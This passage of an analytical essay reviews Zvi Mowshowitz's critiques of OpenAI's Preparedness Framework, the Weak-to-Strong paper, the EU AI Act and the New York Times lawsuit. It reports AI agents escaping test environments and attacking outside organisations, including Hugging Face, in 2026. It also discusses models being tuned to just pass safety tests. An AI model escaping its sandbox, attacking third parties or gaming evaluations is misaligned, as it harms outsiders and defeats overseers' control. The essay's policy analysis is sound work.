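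He also objected that nobody below the board could block a decision. He wanted the Preparedness team, the advisory group, the leadership and the board each to have a veto on risky steps and a "big red button" for emergencies. He compared OpenAI's arrangement to the launch of the space shuttle Challenger, which engineers could advise against but not stop. Wasil proposed vetoes for the head of the Preparedness team and the chair of the advisory group. One of his readers replied that a veto changes who gets the job, because a company might give a post with real power to someone less cautious. The reader added that a perceptive adviser who has to persuade people could be more useful than a veto holder who never notices a problem. The concern about appointments is serious because, under the beta framework, OpenAI's leadership appoints the whole advisory group.

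Mowshowitz thought the rules would work only if OpenAI followed them in spirit. On a scale where medium is 2 and high is 3, he could accept safeguards that brought a model down to a robust 2.0, but not a model that engineers had adjusted to 2.9 so that it just passed. Wasil similarly asked OpenAI to state that training a model against the tests until it passed would not be enough. Mowshowitz added that no small team can discover everything internet users will discover after release, so the thresholds need to allow for abilities that testers miss.

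The beta also relied on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems smarter than people, to help supply safeguards. That December the team published *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a paper on whether a weaker supervisor can train a stronger model. The researchers used a model at GPT-2's level to label examples, then trained GPT-4 on those labels, mistakes included. GPT-4 did better than the weaker model, and with an adjustment that gave more weight to its own confident answers, it came close to GPT-3.5's level on language tasks. The method worked much less well for predicting which chatbot answers people prefer. The researchers acknowledged that future models may imitate human errors more easily than GPT-4 imitated those of a small model. Mowshowitz was underwhelmed by the paper in *AI #43*. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after its leaders, Ilya Sutskever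 and Jan Leike, resigned.

### Version 2

OpenAI replaced the beta on 15 April 2025, just before it released its o3 model. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) differs from the beta in these ways, among others:

| | Beta (2023) | Version 2 (2025) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main categories | Cybersecurity, CBRN, persuasion, autonomy | Cybersecurity, biological and chemical, AI self-improvement |
| Levels | Low, medium, high, critical | High, critical |
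| Critical ability to find and exploit unknown software flaws | In all software projects | In many hardened, critical systems |
| Critical ability in AI research | Fully autonomous research | A superhuman AI researcher, or progress at five times the 2024 pace for several months |
| Tests during training | Include one whenever effective compute more than doubles | At a suitable checkpoint, if forecasts justify it |

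In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz stood by nearly everything in his first review and judged the new version "on net like a step backwards". He approved of the biological and chemical thresholds, which now made more sense to him. He most disliked the removal of persuasion from the framework. OpenAI explained that persuasion did not fit its criteria for severe harm, which it defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It would handle political manipulation through its usage policies and misuse investigations. Mowshowitz suspected that the real obstacle was another new criterion, which required a harm to be either immediate or impossible to remedy. He argued that a very persuasive AI could make itself impossible to remedy by convincing people not to stop it. This is a good argument about the critical level in the beta version,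 defined as a model able to convince almost anyone to act against their own interest, but it is weaker for the everyday political uses that OpenAI's explanation was mostly about.

The new threshold for self-improvement seemed far too high to Mowshowitz. OpenAI's example of unusually fast progress is an improvement as large as the step from its o1 model to o3, achieved in four weeks. If that pace has to last about three months before OpenAI declares the threshold crossed, the company will already have gone through three generations of models. Mowshowitz expected at least four, since each model could help build the next. He acknowledged that this test was only a backstop to the other definition, a superhuman AI researcher, but he thought that definition set the threshold too high as well. A model at the high level needed only better security. By his reading, OpenAI would be content to sell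 access to anything short of a superhuman researcher.

He was less accurate on cybersecurity, where he described the thresholds as reworded but essentially unchanged. Version 2 lowered the critical threshold from all software to many well-protected systems, and a model could break into many such systems without being able to break into everything. He had asked OpenAI for a similar change in 2023, when he suggested replacing "all software projects" in the critical definition with a majority, or even a substantial percentage, of them.

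OpenAI also accepted part of the objection about gaming the tests. The beta measured safeguards by rerunning the same tests on the protected model. In version 2, OpenAI called this a "flawed approach" and promised to assess each safeguard separately. But it dropped the commitment to test at every doubling of effective compute, which Mowshowitz had praised, and left this out of its list of changes. He had warned his readers that the list was incomplete. OpenAI also gave the safety drills lower priority.

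Mowshowitz called the new treatment of dangerous models a large retreat, because OpenAI now said explicitly that it would release them if it judged the safeguards sufficient. A few lines later he conceded, more accurately, that this was not a functional change. The beta version had already allowed such releases, but he had hoped that writing out the plan would show OpenAI that it didn't work. He summarised the decision process, which had also changed little, as "It's Sam Altman's call." The advisory group still could not delay a decision.

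### The first critical model

In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework explaining how its practices fitted new laws in California and the EU, and said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation. In August, OpenAI announced that the preliminary test results of a coming model, Astra, were so strong that the company could not rule out cybersecurity abilities at the critical level. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company would slow development until it had the right safeguards, and had told the US government that it planned to delay the release.

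On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra was the company's first critical model. It explained that, given suitable tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. This follows the wording of version 2. That ability alone would not have been enough under the beta, whose definition required finding flaws in all software. The change that Mowshowitz had asked for, and then overlooked, may therefore have decided the rating, although the beta also allowed a model to be rated critical for novel attacks on hardened targets.

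Two days later, OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) called it the most capable model the company had ever broadly deployed, and said that OpenAI had significantly strengthened its protections against harmful cyber actions. The release fit Mowshowitz's 2025 reading of the plan, which was that a high or even critical rating would lead to more safeguards and then to release. He knew of no safeguards that would plausibly be adequate at the critical level, but OpenAI evidently thinks it has found some.

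The order of events supports Mowshowitz's objection about when to stop. In Version 2, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models became critical. When it announced a rewrite on 18 August, it already had a model that it thought might be critical. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published that day, cites Astra as one of two developments that had shown the growing risks. The company had at least warned of the risk before it was sure, which a rule based on confirmed scores would not require. But it learned of the ability by building a model that had it, which is what Mowshowitz had wanted to prevent.

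The other development came in July 2026, when OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI says that Astra was not involved, so the incident doesn't show that a critical model did damage during development. But it suggests that Mowshowitz was right to worry about abilities below that level, since OpenAI had not yet rated any model critical. However, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the agents were running with reduced safeguards so that the company could test their full abilities. Escaping a test environment is also easier than stealing one's own weights, the ability that the beta had listed as critical.

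Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do. The framework relied on forecasts to trigger precautions early, so such an underestimate weakens it. OpenAI responded with monitoring that adds about 20% to computing costs, and made it compulsory for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its stronger models. It also paused some of that training for about two weeks. In 2025 Mowshowitz had seen no sign of OpenAI taking any precaution that was bad for business. These measures were expensive, but OpenAI also had commercial reasons to take them, because its agents had just broken into another firm's systems.

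By late September, OpenAI wanted stricter conditions on training itself. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that a company should have structured safety documentation before it continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI described safety cases as something to work towards and admitted that they would be hard to make as rigorous for AI.

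OpenAI's current rules are in *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November 2026. OpenAI now reviews a model before it moves from research to use by staff, and again before release. The beta restricted only outside release, so this closes much of the gap that Wasil had found. Frontier models are trained without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. OpenAI had already stopped training and testing its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. It can therefore halt work, and has done so, as Mowshowitz wanted. But he wanted a red button for people who might disagree with the leadership, and a faster way to halt work helps them only if they are allowed to use it.

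According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported the Preparedness team's disbandment in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team remains. Outsiders have gained a larger role. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, assessors from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce will work inside the company. They can publish their findings, although OpenAI may redact confidential material and ask for delays. In 2023 Mowshowitz suggested putting outsiders on the advisory group itself, where they would help write the recommendations to the chief executive.

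## The EU AI Act agreement and the New York Times lawsuit

OpenAI could rewrite its own Preparedness Framework, but two events in December 2023 concerned rules that AI companies could not write themselves. Late on 8 December, negotiators for the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the EU's member states, agreed on the AI Act, a general law on AI. On 27 December, the New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement. Mowshowitz put off judging the AI Act but gave a firm opinion on the lawsuit within days.

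### What the negotiators agreed

The Act sets stricter rules for riskier uses of AI. The European Parliament's press release on the deal, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, lists the banned uses, which include scoring people on their social behaviour, recognising emotions at work or in schools, and building face databases from photographs scraped off the internet. Police may use face recognition in public places only for certain purposes, such as finding a kidnap victim, and need judicial approval first. High-risk systems, which could significantly harm democracy or people's health, safety or rights, are allowed but require an assessment of their effect on fundamental rights. People can demand an explanation when such a system contributes to a decision that affects their rights.

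The Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Developers of all such models must write technical documentation, comply with EU copyright law and publish detailed summaries of the training material. Developers of the most capable models, those with "systemic risk", must also test them (including by attacking them), reduce the risks they find, protect the models against hackers and report serious incidents to the European Commission. The deal set maximum fines of 1.5% to 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, or a fixed sum in euros, depending on the offence.

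### The dispute over regulating models

The rules for general-purpose models had nearly prevented a deal. On 18 November, the day after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, France, Germany and Italy circulated a paper asking for a code of conduct instead of rules in the law, according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*. Meyer (2023) explained in *Europe’s quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt* that under their plan the law would have covered ChatGPT but not GPT-4, the model underneath it. Meyer suspected that the governments wanted to protect domestic companies. Germany was backing the developer Aleph Alpha, and France had Mistral, whose co-founder Cédric O had been President Macron's digital minister and now led its lobbying.

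Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, argued on principle that "we cannot regulate an engine devoid of usage," in a statement that Willison reproduced. He compared language models to the programming language C, saying that governments ban malware but not the language people can use to write it. In October he had told a conference that developers who build applications on a model are responsible for making them safe, according to Sifted's *It is up to developers — not builders — to make AI safe* (2023).

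Mensch was right that the same model can be harmless in one product and harmful in another. But someone who writes malware in C has to know how to do it, whereas a capable model can supply much of the knowledge. The legal scholar Philipp Hacker argued against Mensch's position in Verfassungsblog's *What’s Missing from the EU AI Act* (2023), saying that fixing a fault once in the model is far cheaper than fixing it a thousand times in the products built on it. He cited a study that put compliance costs at about 1% of total development costs for models like Bard and ChatGPT, and thought Mistral could afford that. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, said that even minimal self-regulation would have to cover transparency and cybersecurity, which Parliament was already asking for.

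Hacker's argument is weaker for models anyone can download, like Mistral's. As he pointed out, users can easily remove these models' safeguards, so a fix at the source may not last. He therefore wanted to ban fully open releases above a certain level of ability or training compute, perhaps 10^23 FLOP, which would have been much worse for Mistral than the paperwork it was lobbying against.

According to Agence Europe, negotiators settled the issue in the first 22 hours of the final talks, which began on 6 December, the day Google announced Gemini. Hogan Lovells' *The AI Act is coming* describes the result as a tiered approach, with a stricter regime for high-impact models. Bertuzzi (2025) reported that Mensch still thought the Act premature and too focused on technology, but now considered the rules "in a workable state" and not Europe's biggest problem.

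The AI Act's final text, as reproduced by the data-protection firm DATUREX, presumes that a model has the high-impact capabilities that bring stricter duties if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. President Biden's executive order set its reporting threshold ten times higher, at 10^26, and estimates for Gemini Ultra fall between the two. The order required companies that crossed its threshold to tell the government about their training and safety tests, while the Act requires those that cross its threshold to test the model and reduce its risks.

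Hacker believed that only GPT-4, and perhaps Gemini and one or two others, had crossed the EU's compute threshold, and that smaller models were already dangerous enough to need safety rules. Two days after the deal, Mistral released Mixtral 8x7B, which matched or beat GPT-3.5 on many benchmarks despite its smaller size. As developers learn to build more capable models with the same amount of compute, a fixed threshold will miss more of them, so the Act lets the Commission change it.

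### Mowshowitz's decision to wait

In the section of *AI #42* called "The EU AI Act", Mowshowitz wrote that the negotiators had reached a compromise but that he didn't know what it said. He had drafted a discussion of claims in secondary sources about whether the Act exempted open-source models, restricted mathematics, crippled every small business, or defined AI so broadly that it included taking an average in Excel. He dropped the draft, saying he wanted to find out what the Act actually said before reporting on it. He complained that press coverage had been terrible at explaining the bill, and asked for help so that he wouldn't have to read the whole thing himself.

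Hacker had answered one of these questions the day before, when he wrote that the deal left open-source models unregulated unless they posed systemic risk. But many details depended on wording the public had not seen. SCL's *European Parliament and Council reach provisional agreement on AI Act* noted on 11 December that officials still had to finalise and translate the text. The Council of the EU did not add the final compromise text to its press release, *Artificial intelligence act* (2023), until 2 February 2024. Mowshowitz therefore had good reason to wait, especially since he had just had to reverse his verdict on Google's staged video.

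Mowshowitz's reason was weaker. He wrote that nothing would take effect for "several years" and that a lot would have changed by then. DLA Piper's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) and Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) give the dates for general-purpose models. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the old and new dates for high-risk systems.

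| Part of the Act | Starting date | Time after *AI #42* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Banned uses | 2 February 2025 | Under 14 months |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Under 20 months |
| Commission's powers to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | Under 32 months |
| Duties for many high-risk systems | 2 December 2027, moved from 2 August 2026 | Almost 4 years |

Mowshowitz's "several years" fits the high-risk duties, but only because the EU postponed them. It was wrong for the bans and for the general-purpose duties, which are the part of the Act closest to his worries about powerful AI. He could have been more careful even then, since SCL had reported that the Act would apply after two years, with exceptions for some provisions.

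His prediction that a lot would change held up better. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the law that delayed the high-risk duties also added new bans. It took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties were due to start. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* notes that several member states have yet to appoint the national authorities that will supervise certain AI systems.

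Mowshowitz did not mention that critics who waited until the rules took effect would be too late to influence the final text of the deal or the code of practice that tells developers of general-purpose AI how to comply. In December 2023, Parliament and the member states had not yet formally approved the deal, and nobody had written the code, which the Commission published in July 2025.

### The Commission's inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic

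The Commission's new powers may soon face their first big test. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic's Claude reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Constantin (2026) reported in October, in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, that the EU's AI Office had begun looking into both companies. The Commission asked them for details of the breaches and whether any EU-based organisation had been affected.

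On 4 December 2026, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or be delayed until January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales if it finds that the company broke the rules for general-purpose models.

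The Act may not apply to the incidents, because it exempts research and both happened during tests. Stanciuc writes that, according to Bloomberg's sources, they could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Legal experts had questioned that reading in October. The incidents also expose a gap in Mensch's proposal that governments regulate what people use models for. These agents attacked outsiders during their developers' own tests, before any customer had built a product on them. A law about products would not have covered these attacks, though ordinary laws against hacking might.

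### Biden's executive order

In *AI #42* Mowshowitz announced his first article for Vox, on Biden's executive order on AI and the debates around it. He found traditional media slower than he was used to, so the article was less timely than he wanted, but he thought Vox had helped him improve it.

A week earlier, in *AI #41*, he noted that Donald Trump had promised to cancel the order if elected. Mowshowitz encouraged readers to tell others and debate the issue, since he believed the public agreed with him. *AI #42* cited polls showing strong support for holding AI legally liable for harms, with only small differences between the parties. But he warned that the issue did not yet matter enough to voters to win elections.

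Trump won the 2024 election and revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. This ended the federal reporting threshold less than two weeks before the EU's bans took effect. Mowshowitz had set the Act aside and considered the order urgent enough for a magazine article, but the order was revoked before any of the Act's main rules applied. A 2025 California law on the most powerful models still uses the figure of 10^26 FLOP.

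### The New York Times lawsuit

The AI Act requires summaries of training data partly because Europe's creative industries wanted developers to disclose where their data came from. In the United States, copyright owners went to court. The Times alleged that OpenAI had trained its models on Times articles without permission and that ChatGPT could reproduce some of them almost word for word.

In *AI #44*, Mowshowitz quoted an analysis by Cecilia Ziniti, an intellectual property lawyer, who called the suit the best case yet that generative AI infringes copyright. One exhibit showed the copied words in red and ChatGPT's own words in black, which she thought was designed to sway a jury. Mowshowitz liked the suit's focus on ChatGPT's outputs because he considered "your outputs copy us" a much better argument than "your inputs come from us".

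Mowshowitz asked how the Times had obtained these passages. The usual way to get a near-exact copy of an article is to ask for one, and he would have been surprised if the model reproduced ordinary Times prose without a prompt that mentioned the newspaper or requested a quotation. He thought the exceptions were a handful of famous texts. He quoted Kevin Bryan, who gave the examples of "Snow Fall", a feature from 2012, and a much-shared restaurant review. Other websites had repeated their paragraphs dozens of times. A language model learns to predict the next word, so when a passage appears many times in its training data, the most likely continuation of the opening is the rest of the passage. Bryan wrote that the model tends to make up the text of less famous articles.

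Mowshowitz had applied the same reasoning earlier in that roundup to Midjourney, an image generator that could produce near copies of a still from the film *Dune*. He concluded that, in practice, ChatGPT infringes copyright on a passage only when everyone else already does.

This explains how the copying happens, but it is a poor legal defence, since a publisher does not lose its rights to an article because other people have copied it. Bryan also argued that GPT-4 is too small to store its whole training set. That may be true, but the Times only needed to show that GPT-4 could reproduce some articles nearly intact, and its exhibit contained a hundred examples. A hundred seems like a lot if only a handful of famous texts are affected, though some less famous articles may also have spread widely.

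Mowshowitz also saw little damage to the Times, because a prompt that reproduces whole articles stops working once many people use it. The suit also complained about invented articles, including one in which Microsoft's Bing claimed that the Times had linked orange juice to lymphoma. He thought this complaint was flimsy and considered it unwise to mix bad arguments with good ones. Still, he wrote that the case had "strong legal merit" and that the Times would probably win unless the parties settled.

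He did not expect an easy settlement. The Times said it had approached OpenAI in April, and OpenAI had just agreed to pay Axel Springer, the publisher of Politico, for its content. Ziniti guessed that OpenAI had hoped to pay seven or eight figures, while the Times wanted more, plus ongoing royalties. Mowshowitz thought this was likely and suspected that the newspaper was "after blood, not cash".

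Some of the people Mowshowitz quoted worried about the effects of a Times victory. Tyler Benster argued that OpenAI could afford licences but open-source developers could not, and hoped that courts would punish only copying in outputs, not training. Mowshowitz replied that open-source developers have to pay for things like everyone else. He thought the amount to be paid mattered more than who won. He could see a case for compulsory licences at reasonable prices, as in music, and also for letting owners name their price, but he rejected a price of zero, at least at scale, because society needs a way to support creators.

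Another commenter, Quantian, brought up Google's scanning of millions of books. Mowshowitz answered that Google had obviously been wrong to try to give away other people's property for free. His answer leaves out the precedent most useful to OpenAI. In 2015, the federal appeals court that covers New York, where the Times sued, ruled that Google's scanning was fair use, a legal exception that allows some copying without permission. Google showed users only short snippets of books still under copyright, and the court stressed that these did not replace the originals. The ruling therefore helps OpenAI defend its training much more than it helps the company defend a chatbot that reproduces whole paragraphs.

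Later rulings have split in a similar way. In *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*, The Rio Times (November 2026) reported that two California judges found in June 2025 that AI companies had made fair use of books in training, though one warned that such copying will often be illegal. Neither case was based on a chatbot giving users long copies of the authors' work, the part of the New York Times's case that Mowshowitz praised. Anthropic, the defendant in one of the cases, paid $1.5 billion to settle separate claims about pirated books. In September 2026, a federal appeals court ruled against ROSS Intelligence, which had trained a legal search tool on a competitor's case summaries, but the court distinguished the tool from generative AI.

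The court combined the Times's own case with suits by authors and other publishers. The combined cases were still pending, according to the Authors Alliance's *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation* (November 2026). Mowshowitz was right to expect a long fight, but his prediction that the Times would win remains untested.
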